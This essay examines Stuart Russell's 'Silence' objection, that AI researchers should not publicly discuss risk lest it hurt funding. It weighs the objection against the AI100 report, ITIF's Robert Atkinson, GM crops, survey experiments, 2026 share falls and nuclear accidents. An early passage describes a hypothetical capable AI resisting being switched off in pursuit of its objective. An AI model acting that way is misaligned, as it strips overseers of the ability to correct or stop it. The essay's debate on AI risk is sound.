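# Russell's "Silence" objection: should AI researchers keep quiet about risk to protect their field?

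## What the "Silence" objection says and who has made it

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. Over 1,375 universities in 119 countries use it, according to *Stuart Russell*, Carnegie Corporation of New York's profile of him as a 2019 fellow. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, Russell argues that AI research could be catastrophic for humanity if it succeeds in its present form. Chapter 6 covers the replies he has had from colleagues and critics, including one he calls "Silence", which is that researchers should not mention the risks because it would be bad for funding. More broadly, the objection is that AI researchers should not discuss AI risk publicly because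 doing so endangers the field's funding, freedom or reputation.

Russell traces the risk to what he calls the standard model of AI, not to machines that hate people. In this model, engineers design systems "to optimize a fixed, known objective" (Russell, 2022, *If We Succeed*). People cannot write down everything they care about, so any objective they supply will leave something out, and a very capable machine will pursue the objective at the expense of whatever is missing. King Midas had the same problem when he got exactly what he asked for. Switching the machine off may not work, because a machine that understands its situation has a reason to prevent it. Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on the book, explains why: "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead." The most extreme form of this danger is existential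 risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future.

In the spring of 2014, when the film *Transcendence*, about a scientist who becomes a runaway computer, was in cinemas, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an opinion article urging readers not to dismiss the idea as science fiction. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. *The AI Wars* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Tegmark heads, reports that hardly any AI researchers worried about safety even at the start of 2015. Two open letters, a conference in Puerto Rico, a $10 million donation from Elon Musk for safety research and many newspaper articles followed. Russell also lectured on the subject in Cambridge, where he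 challenged common misconceptions about the risks, according to *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015). As the subject drew more attention, people complained that talk of risk was hurting the field.

### Where silence sits in chapter 6

In the chapter he called "The Not-So-Great Debate", Russell allows that reasonable objections to the case for AI risk could exist, but adds, "I have yet to see such an objection" (quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, 2020).

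Russell sorts the replies by the kind of "but" they start with. Denial is the claim that the problem cannot be real, perhaps because superhuman AI is impossible or too far off to matter. What Russell calls deflection accepts that a risk may be real but argues against addressing or discussing it. The remaining replies propose quick fixes that begin "can't we just", such as switching the AI off, putting it in a box or merging with the machines. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such arguments, reproduces the passage in which Russell makes these distinctions. That passage already includes the idea that "it's best not to mention them at all" as a form of deflection.

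Russell describes three forms of deflection in the chapter. The first is to argue that nobody can control research, to which Russell answers that scientists already limit their own work on editing human genes. The second is whataboutery, which means answering a point about risk by changing the subject, typically to AI's benefits. Russell's example is a remark by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars. Russell ranks the third form, silence, as the most extreme. This ranking makes sense, because a person who asks for silence wants to prevent the argument about AI risk, while a person who brings up road deaths is still taking part in it and can lose.

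Russell gives two examples (pp. 158–159 of the Viking edition). *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report by the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (known as the AI100 report), warns that fear and suspicion could slow AI or drive it underground and so impede work on safety. The other example is an argument that Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), made in a 2015 debate. Russell concedes that how to describe risks to the media is a valid question, but he sums up the message of both examples as "Don't mention the risks; it would be bad for funding."

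That sentence is Russell's paraphrase. Neither Atkinson nor the AI100 panel was so blunt, and the paraphrase fits one much better than the other.

### The AI100 report

Stanford University hosts the One Hundred Year Study (AI100), which convenes a panel of experts every five years to assess the state of AI. The first panel had seventeen members and was chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone. Its task was to describe how AI might change life in a typical North American city by 2030. Russell cites a warning from the end of the report's executive summary. If society approaches AI "primarily with fear and suspicion", the panel wrote, "missteps that slow AI's development or drive it underground will result", and important work on safety and reliability will suffer. The panel added that society could gain a great deal by approaching AI with a more open mind.

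In context, the warning is a forecast about the public mood. The panel did not tell researchers what to say or leave out, and it did not mention money in the warning. It was worried about a loss to safety work, so the warning is an odd example of putting funding before safety.

Elsewhere the panel asked for more discussion, which suggests it did not want to keep the subject quiet. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, Grosz and Stone (2018), who chaired the project's standing committee and its first panel, listed the messages they thought most important. One was that "a vigorous and informed debate" about steering AI was urgently needed, and another was that society spent too little on research into AI's social effects. The panel also wanted AI systems open enough for independent academics, government experts and journalists to examine them for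 fairness, security and privacy.

Russell is partly right, though. The panel wanted debate about matters such as privacy, bias and jobs. On the danger that concerns Russell, it "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and added that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell complained that the panel offered no argument or evidence for this, and he suspected tribalism, an instinct to unite against a perceived attack on AI. In the same article, he names two of the panel's seventeen members, Oren Etzioni and Rodney Brooks, and criticises their arguments. Grosz and Stone gave a more innocent explanation, that the panel deliberately gave little weight to views it thought excessively optimistic or pessimistic because it wanted a sober assessment to set against the popular press.

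Whichever explanation is right, someone who relied on the AI100 report in 2016 would have learned almost nothing about existential risk. But the panel left the subject out because it considered the danger fictional, and it published that opinion. This counts as denial in Russell's scheme, and he cites the report as an example of it. Silence, as a form of deflection, requires someone to accept that the risk may be real and still want it unmentioned, and the panel did not accept that the risk may be real.

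### What Atkinson said

Atkinson is the better example. ITIF, a Washington think tank that campaigns for policies favourable to new technology, held a debate on 30 June 2015 called *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* Russell was on the panel with Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and the roboticists Ronald Arkin and Manuela Veloso.

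Atkinson did not tell anyone to stop working on safety. He supported funding for safety measures, as InsideSources reported, and in ITIF's own account, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), he agreed that the work should be happening already. He objected to "doomsday scenarios", which he thought could dry up research funds or set off a backlash that halted progress. IDG News Service's *Robot apocalypse unlikely, but researchers need to understand AI risks* (2015) gives the steps of the argument. Experts voice a concern; some policymakers and journalists seize on the picture of a robot apocalypse; frightened governments then limit what they spend on AI; the technology grows more slowly. Atkinson went on to rebuke the other panellists for earlier statements that, in his words, "suggest to policymakers and suggest to the media that we could all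 die". He also accused some of them of Luddism, according to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*

He suggested that, instead of making such statements, researchers could present themselves as responsible scientists who were building safety into their machines, and add that "we're pretty sure it's going to work."

"Pretty sure it's going to work" is a claim about the odds as well as a choice of tone, and Russell and Soares, who were both on the stage, did not believe it. Russell told the same audience that there was "not nearly enough work on making sure it isn't a threat". Soares replied that even a one-in-twenty risk of human extinction from AI would be "a huge frickin' deal." To follow the script, each would have had to omit or misstate part of what he thought. So Atkinson was content for researchers to talk about safety engineering, but wanted them to stop telling policymakers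 and the press that AI might kill everyone. Russell's paraphrase of that position is harsh but recognisable.

The dispute continued in December 2015, when ITIF nominated "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" for its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for the year's worst anti-technology ideas. Three days later, Russell and Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that Atkinson seemed once again to want researchers to "hide potential risks to humanity" to protect their funding, a charge that reappears in the book. That nomination won the award in January with 27 percent of a public vote. In ITIF's announcement (2016), Atkinson repeated that doomsday talk "spooks policymakers and the public" and was likely to erode support for research.

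Atkinson's case did not rest on funding alone. At the debate he also suggested that the danger was limited because nobody could yet build a robot with intentions of its own. By June 2016, in *It's Going to Kill Us and Other Myths*, ITIF was describing AI systems as "no different than shovels or tractors" and listing human extermination among five myths. Anyone who believes that has a coherent reason to want less talk of extinction, without concealing anything. The pure form of the Silence objection, in which a speaker believes the danger is serious and still advises colleagues to keep it from the public, is much harder to find in print, since someone who sincerely held that view would be unlikely to publish it.

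### Other versions, and a private one

Russell had been noting the objection for some time before he gave it a heading. In his slides for a January 2017 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, he listed "Don't mention risks, it might be bad for funding" among the "reasons not to pay attention". He answered it in one line by pointing to nuclear power, genetically modified crops, tobacco and global warming. He published an essay that year under nearly the same title, "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", and a set of university course slides on the essay has the objection in the same words, alongside others such as "We're the experts, we build the AI systems, trust us." In the later book, Russell changed "might be bad for funding" to "would be".

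Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, calls the objection "Keep it Quiet" in his taxonomy of arguments against worrying about AI. He describes a wider set of fears than Russell does. Public discussion of AI risk might lose the field its research funding, but it might also bring government regulation, damage the field's reputation or set off another AI "winter". He classifies all of these as "biased objections", along with the complaint that safety work slows research down. That label is a little hasty, because a motive to believe that talk of risk is harmful, which people whose salaries depend on AI do have, does not settle whether the harm is real.

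Yampolskiy also reports a case of researchers worrying in private about what colleagues publish, which neither of Russell's examples shows. After a paper appeared on how someone might deliberately design a malevolent AI, "some senior researchers" contacted its authors to express concern about what such a publication might do to the future development and funding of AI research. The evidence is thin, because Yampolskiy does not name the researchers, say how many there were or quote their messages, and expressing concern about a paper is not quite the same as asking its authors to withdraw it. Apart from any worry about funding, a paper on building a malevolent AI might also trouble a reader because somebody could use it.

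### The memory of the AI winters

The "winter" in Yampolskiy's list refers to an AI winter, a period in which disappointment with AI cuts its funding and standing. Older researchers remember well the winters of the 1970s and late 1980s. In getAbstract's interview *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, Russell dates the first burst bubble to the late 1960s. In Britain, deep cuts followed a sceptical review of the field by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. The late-1980s collapse also hit industry. HackerNoon's *Long Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of press coverage, found that concern about lack of progress in AI peaked in 1988, as the most significant winter began. One article from that May, about a change of chief executive at the computer maker Symbolics, blamed the industry's setbacks on its failure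 to live up to its promises.

The fear of another AI winter was still current when the AI100 panel and Atkinson were writing. Fortune's *A.I. keeps on trucking despite threats of a long and cold winter* (2021) recalled that some experts feared one around 2016, when enthusiasm was at a peak. Michael Littman, a co-author of the second AI100 report, told the magazine that the field had since "dodged our first threat". Researchers who had already seen grants and companies disappear once had reason to worry about anything that might unsettle their funders.

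But sponsors left during the AI winters because researchers and companies had delivered much less than they promised, not out of fear of what AI might do. The winters are therefore a good reason to be careful with predictions, including the prediction that superhuman AI is close, which can lead to disappointment in the field whether the person making it welcomes or fears the prospect. They give much less support to the idea that sponsors will withdraw from a technology because its own experts call it dangerous.

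## Does talk of risk harm the field?

Genetically modified (GM) crops are a better precedent for the Silence objection than the AI winters are. In 2016 Russell met advisers to David Cameron, then the British prime minister, at Downing Street. They feared that the AI debate was starting to resemble the European debate over GM crops, which they thought had led to premature and overly restrictive rules on growing and labelling the crops. Russell, who recounts the meeting in *Human Compatible*, thought their fear had some validity.

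The strongest form of the objection underlies that worry and extends the chain of causes that Atkinson described. In this version, warnings frighten the public and its politicians, and then sponsors withdraw their money or governments bring in rules tight enough to stop useful work. Safety research shrinks along with the rest, so the experts who gave the warning get less of what they asked for. Someone who believes this can advise silence without being greedy or indifferent to the danger.

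### What happened with GM crops

The European Union did restrict GM crops. It stopped approving new ones in 1998, did not resume until 2004, and in the meantime adopted strict rules on labelling and traceability.

It is much less clear that warnings from experts were the cause. Most of the scientists who worked on the crops defended them, and environmental groups led the campaign against them. The crops also arrived at a terrible time. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that British beef was safe, ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle. The first large shipments of American GM soya reached Europe later that year. Experts did play some part. In 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in an experiment, which led to much alarmed press coverage before the Royal Society judged the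 work flawed.

It is hard to say how much each of these contributed, but the beef scandal counts against using GM crops as an argument for silence. Ministers had been telling the public something close to Atkinson's "we're pretty sure it's going to work", and when they turned out to be wrong, many people stopped trusting official assurances about food. Russell thinks the GM debate succumbed to tribalism. In his account, one side denied or concealed the risks and called its critics Luddites, the other was convinced that nobody could ever solve the problems, and each treated a member who conceded anything as a traitor. If he is right, concealing the risks was part of what went wrong.

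In genetic engineering, the researchers themselves also raised the alarm. In the early 1970s, biologists began to worry that splicing genes from one organism into another could endanger health and the environment. Two meetings at Asilomar in California, in 1973 and 1975, led first to a moratorium and then to safety guidelines matched to the risk of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health, which pays for nearly all basic medical research in the United States, started setting up an advisory committee right after the second meeting. The resulting rules forbade some experiments, such as certain ones with toxin genes. But the NIH kept funding the field, and gene splicing became the basis of an industry.

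The later restrictions on inherited changes to the human genome also did not push that work underground, the outcome the AI100 panel feared for AI. Russell judged in 2019 that the international consensus against such changes had held almost completely, even though the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the year before that he had edited human embryos, at least two of which led to live births. Russell limits the comparison, because editing embryos is easy to identify, needs specialised equipment and belongs to a branch of medicine that governments already watch closely, and none of this is true of general-purpose AI.

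### How frightened do people get?

The chain starts only if warnings frighten people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, measured how much they do. The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

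The existential headlines slightly raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Participants in that experiment also thought existential catastrophe less likely than immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. A person can hold these beliefs about what AI might do without wanting to cut research funding.

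People who want the public to be more engaged with AI have run into the same difficulty. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and are bad at picturing exponential growth. People become concerned more readily about unemployment, damaged relationships or mental health. This is awkward for the objection. If the aim were to avoid alarming the public, researchers would do better to keep quiet about unemployment than about extinction, yet the AI100 panel was happy to discuss jobs.

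Atkinson could fairly answer that his argument depended on policymakers and journalists, not the average voter. A few frightened officials could do a lot of damage to a research budget. To find out whether they did, we need to look at research funding.

### Investment since the warnings began

By 2019, five years after Russell's article with the three physicists, venture funds, governments and large companies were putting tens of billions of dollars a year into AI. Russell wrote that the field had received more money in those five years than in its entire previous history. Over almost exactly the same period, prominent people had been saying in public that AI might end the human race. Enrollment in Russell's AI course at Berkeley also grew, from twenty-five students in 1990, during the second AI winter, to over nine hundred by the time of the book.

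In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This warning was much blunter and came from people much closer to the technology, but it did not cause an AI winter either. In November 2026, UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30 percent of the data-centre capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Companies would hardly have planned so much construction if their backers had pulled out in 2023.

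None of this proves that the warnings were harmless. From about 2011 machines improved quickly at translation and at recognising speech and images, and that progress could have both attracted investors and alarmed researchers. Investment might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Some funding could also have shrunk while the total rose, for example if a cautious public agency cut its grants while companies spent more. But Atkinson forecast that doomsday talk could dry up research funds, and a loss on that scale would be hard to miss.

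The claim that safety research would shrink along with the rest of the field looks even weaker. Musk gave $10 million for safety research in 2015, less than a thousandth of what investors were putting into AI each year by 2019. Safety takes up so little of the total that a government could spend less on AI overall and still spend ten times as much on making it safe.

### The share falls of 2026

Better evidence for the objection came in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down and other executives backed him. On Monday 14 September the Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 147 points, and CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) links the fall to the executives' appeal. Shares in chipmakers and in SoftBank, a Japanese company that invests heavily in AI, also dropped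 as investors reacted, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Stocks Tumble In Asian Markets*. Scott (2026) reports in *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call* that chip stocks lost 5.9 percent in one session.

Investors sold after influential executives spoke about danger, but the executives had also asked for slower development. Slower development means fewer orders for chips, so even an investor who thought the danger was nonsense would have had the same reason to sell. A researcher who says that AI might cause human extinction, and asks for more work on preventing it, gives investors much less reason to sell. The defender of silence can reply that such talk eventually leads to calls for a slowdown, as it did for some of the most powerful people in the industry in 2026.

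On 5 November, the Nasdaq lost nearly 1,300 points, almost nine times as many as on that Monday in September. Shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell 9 percent, and shares in its rival AMD fell 15 percent. The Korea Times attributes the fall to doubts about how companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off, delays in building data centres, and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, points to fears that newly elected Democratic governors would pause data-centre construction. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) likewise attributes the fall to the election's likely effect on the AI sector.

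The political part of the November fall is relevant to the objection, since tighter rules are one of the harms it predicts. Fitzgerald (2026), in *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory*, reports that investors expected more regulation and more oversight by Congress. But the fall counts against speaking about risk only if researchers' warnings helped to elect the Democrats or shape their plans, and these accounts attribute the losses to data centres and finance. A lower share price also doesn't directly reduce a research budget. The most likely link between the two is the cost of borrowing, which did rise in November, when the price of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, reached a record. If that continued, AI companies would have less to spend on research of every kind, but lenders can doubt that they will be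 repaid without hearing any warning about extinction.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics want less talk of extinction because they think it draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting, not because they want to protect AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter wrote in *No need to wait for the future* (Oxford Internet Institute, May 2023) that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to those people and to the planet. One present harm they cited was the water and energy that data centres consume. Nature's editors took the same side a month later in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They also complained that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation about risk and regulation, while other communities are left out.

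The philosopher Huw Price answered them that summer in a paper with Matthew Connolly, and then at greater length in his own essay, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023). He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophe of one in 100,000, while its own engineers put the risk at about one in a hundred.

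For AI, Price suggests a risk limit based on commercial aviation. With roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in ten million per flight. He offers this as a very crude ceiling for a technology that might threaten the whole species. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction, which is half a million times Price's limit. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be far too high to dismiss, so critics need to show more than that extinction is unlikely.

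Price's principle is a good answer to the *Nature* editors' phrase "fearmongering narratives", but a weaker one to the charge of distraction, because a risk can be worth taking seriously and still draw attention away from other concerns. Price replies that we should care about both, and Yampolskiy, in a later survey written with Vemir Ambartsoumean, also denies that safety is an either-or matter. But as Price admits, time and money are finite. Whether one concern actually displaces the other is an empirical question.

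Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether headlines about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms, and they found no consistent evidence that they do. In the first experiment, people who had read such headlines rated AI's capacity to cause immediate harms slightly higher than the control group did, by 0.18 points out of five. In the second, the same kind of headlines lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, the only result that looks like distraction. That effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment.

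The experiments are good evidence that a reader can worry about both kinds of harm, but they cannot settle the *Nature* editors' other complaint, about who gets to speak. A minister who spends an hour with the head of an AI company has less time to meet someone who was refused a loan by a faulty algorithm, and a survey of newspaper readers would not measure that. The remedy would be to invite more people, and researchers who think the larger danger is real could help with that while still speaking about the danger.

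### Warnings as advertising

The *Nature* editors also argued that doomsday talk, by presenting AI as an all-powerful machine, makes nations compete to develop it and so "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Atkinson feared almost exactly the reverse. Both wanted less talk of catastrophe, but if one is right about its main effect, the other's reason for wanting less of it is mistaken.

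Both claims could be true if they are about different funders. A legislator who hears that AI could kill everyone may hesitate over a research grant, while a venture investor hears that AI will be extraordinarily powerful and wants a share of it. Russell partly agrees with the second point, writing that to say AI will be powerful enough to have a global impact is "a compliment to the field rather than an insult". But the two effects would then work in opposite directions, so anyone who predicts that warnings will ruin the field has to account for the money they bring in.

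Share prices fell in September in the same week that AI executives issued warnings, which is a problem for the advertising theory that such warnings are mainly a way to raise money. Perhaps a warning helps raise money only when it comes without a request to slow down. If so, listeners should be more suspicious of executives who describe a terrible danger and propose to change nothing.

Critics who call warnings hype are questioning the motives of the people who give them, but people who play down the danger can have motives too. In the 1950s tobacco companies responded to evidence that smoking caused cancer by persuading officials and the public that the science was unsettled, and other industries later did the same over acid rain and global warming. AI companies have enough money to copy them, and would have a reason to if regulation threatened their profits. Some academics have a milder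 motive: protecting the reputation of a field that has been through two AI winters. When Russell was writing his book, there were only hints of either motive, and most of the sceptics seemed to be arguing in good faith.

The same interest in avoiding regulation could lead a company to talk about the danger in order to look responsible, much as polluting companies advertise their concern for the environment. Knowing that a speaker has money at stake is therefore not enough to tell whether they are exaggerating the danger or playing it down. With tobacco, people could turn to doctors who did not work for the industry, but many of the people best able to judge how dangerous AI is are building it. If the public ignored everyone with an interest in the answer, it would lose the judgment of many of these experts.

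## Russell's replies and the comparison with nuclear power

Advice to talk less about risk has a practical flaw, whatever the motives behind it. Russell points out that if nobody knew about the risks, nobody would fund research on reducing them or have any reason to do it.

This refutes the case for complete silence, but Atkinson wanted safety work to go ahead, and a few experts can work on a danger without telling the public. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented the idea the next year and had the patent kept secret. In 1939 he urged colleagues not to publish their results on uranium, for fear that German scientists would use them. People now call such results an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm. Szilard wanted to hide the method but not the danger, and that same summer he helped write the letter,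 signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible.

Experts can work on a danger in private only if a funder already believes the danger is real. A senator who hears that researchers are "pretty sure it's going to work" has little reason to vote for more safety research.

### Pinker and the culture of safety

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker finds a more hopeful reason to worry less in the "culture of safety" of advanced societies. A century ago, Western countries tolerated shocking numbers of accidental deaths at work, at home and in transport. Governments and engineers then used accident statistics to write regulations and improve designs, and these death rates fell by more than 95 percent from their peaks. Pinker complains that people who predict disaster from AI write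 as if none of this had happened, and as if engineers will suddenly hand control of the physical world to untested machines.

Russell takes Pinker to mean that calling attention to the risks is inappropriate and counterproductive. That goes further than Pinker does in his essay, where he blames alarm about suitcase bombs and home-made bioweapons for pushing governments into useless surveillance but does not ask anyone to keep quiet. Russell answers that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things could fail and finding ways to prevent it. Telling them not to bother because the culture will fix the problem is, he says, like telling witnesses to a hit-and-run not to call an ambulance because someone will call one.

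The history of road safety supports Russell here, because some of the progress that Pinker admires came from critics the industry would rather not have heard. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused American carmakers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life. The next year Congress passed a law that led to the first national safety standards for cars.

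The ambulance comparison is weak in that a tenth call about the same accident achieves nothing. Pinker thinks engineers are already dealing with the risks, because testing is part of their job. He argued this to Russell in a podcast debate, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential* (2020). Pinker supported looking for failures before using a system, but he thought some of Russell's examples, such as a machine that gives people tumours in order to cure cancer, were too absurd for engineers to need a warning.

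Russell replied that testing could not do as much as Pinker hoped. Intel tried billions of calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed an error in the chip's arithmetic, and a proper test of a very capable AI would have to simulate its effects on the entire world. He also thought the fault lay in the standard model, since any list of objectives leaves something out. If he is right, checking products one by one will not help much, because they all share the flaw.

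Russell conceded in the same debate that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He thought people would probably get early warnings and then either restrict the technology or work out how to make it safe. His view is surprisingly close to Pinker's, but his optimism depends on people passing the warnings on.

### What people knew before Chernobyl

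Russell cites Chernobyl, the Soviet plant where a reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, to counter Pinker's confidence in the culture of safety. The example is not entirely fair, since Pinker was praising open societies and the Soviet Union was not one. But it is useful for examining the effects of silence, because investigators later established who had known about the reactor's faults.

One of the faults was in the control rods, which contained a material that absorbs neutrons and so slows the chain reaction. Operators raised the rods to increase power and lowered them to reduce it or shut the reactor down. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out,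 and the reaction at the bottom of the core could briefly speed up. In some conditions, an emergency shutdown could therefore cause a surge of power.

Engineers measured the effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. This account comes from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their earlier findings. A letter about the Ignalina tests, translated by Forgotten Chernobyl, also mentions slightly smaller effects at Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4. The chief design engineer told the other plants with this type of reactor about the effect and said he would change the design, but he did not. The plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended either. Apparently many people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

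So some people did speak up, and nobody acted. The operators knew much less. After an accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad in 1975, officials blamed a manufacturing defect and did not tell operators of the other reactors that the design was at fault. New rules then required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. According to an account in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl understood this as a way to control how power was distributed. The designers had not warned them that the shutdown system could become dangerous with too few rods in the core. The reactor was below the required minimum on the night of the explosion.

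The IAEA's advisers did not excuse the operators, who had changed the test plan on the spot. They could not say for certain what started the surge, but they thought the rods had probably been decisive. They judged that an independent review would surely have revealed the design's faults. Less than a month and a half after the explosion, Soviet officials announced the main technical remedies, including a limit on how far operators could raise the rods. They could hardly have done this so quickly unless the engineers already knew what was wrong.

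Soviet experts still left the rods out of the account they gave in Vienna that August, which blamed the operators. Nuclear professionals elsewhere endorsed the emphasis on human error and stressed how different Western reactors were, according to another article in Nuclear Engineering International. But some foreign analysts had trouble reproducing the surge from the Soviet data and looked for another cause. It took them about a year to work out the rod effect, which insiders had known about since 1983. The analysts proposed it publicly, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

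Atkinson could reply, correctly, that he never wanted engineers to hide faults from operators or from one another, and that Chernobyl is not evidence about how to talk to newspapers. But Soviet engineers did tell one another about the rods, and that was not enough to get them fixed. No independent regulator or journalist was in a position to embarrass the designers into acting.

### Secrecy and reassurance in the United States

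American officials faced more critics and still tried to keep bad news from them. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an estimate that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. It had the study updated in 1964 and 1965 for the larger reactors companies were planning, but did not publish the new estimate of up to 45,000 deaths. Critics of nuclear power obtained the papers in 1973, which gave them a frightening number and proof that officials had hidden it. Congress abolished the AEC the following year, largely because it thought one agency should not both promote and regulate an industry.

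The withheld study did not show how likely such an accident was. A later government study, WASH-1400, estimated in 1975 that there would be one accident with core damage per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a forum post about the estimate, says reactors had run for only about 500 reactor-years by March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such accident by then was about 2.5 percent. A commenter suggested that the 500 figure might cover only the United States and that the world total was between 1,000 and 1,500, which would make the chance 5 to 7 percent.

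The Three Mile Island accident makes WASH-1400's estimate look optimistic, but one accident cannot prove it wrong, because unlikely things happen and the study had not examined that type of reactor. The government had published the study, so other scientists could check it. In January 1979, two months before the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's reassuring summary. Outside scientists could not correct the AEC's 1965 estimate in the same way, because they had not seen it.

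The accident at Three Mile Island also followed a warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water but recovered in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, wrote to colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the company did not send such instructions to its other customers. Thirteen months after his memo, a valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island, and the operators there made the same mistake.

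After that accident, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share reports of incidents. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), Bhardwaj recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model for AI companies, which are "hostages of one another" because one firm's recklessness puts pressure on the rest. The institute keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, so a defender of silence could fairly cite it as evidence that companies can be candid with one another without telling the public. But it works alongside a public regulator that can shut a plant down, and the companies founded it only after an accident had caused widespread alarm.

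### What accidents did to the industry

Under "Silence", Russell uses Chernobyl only to answer Pinker. He makes another argument from nuclear power a page earlier, in his answer to whataboutery. He argues that there will be no benefits if nobody deals with the risks, and his evidence is that Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan severely curtailed the growth of nuclear power. The argument also works against Atkinson, because if accidents harm a field more than warnings do, even someone who cares only about its funding has a reason to want the warnings.

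In the book, Russell says that since 1990 the world has commissioned nuclear plants at about a tenth of the rate before Chernobyl. In the article based on it, Russell applies the same fraction to the net capacity added each year from 1991 to 2010, which fits the IAEA's statistics better. World nuclear capacity grew by almost 23 gigawatts a year from the end of 1980 to the end of 1985 (from about 133 to about 246), and by slightly under 3 a year from the end of 1990 to the end of 2010 (from about 318 to about 375). The later rate is about an eighth of the earlier one, and closer to a tenth of the rate in 1984 and 1985, the busiest years. The number of reactors connected to the grid each year fell less steeply, from about 26 to about 4, or to roughly a sixth. Net capacity growth slowed more because it also subtracts the capacity of plants that closed.

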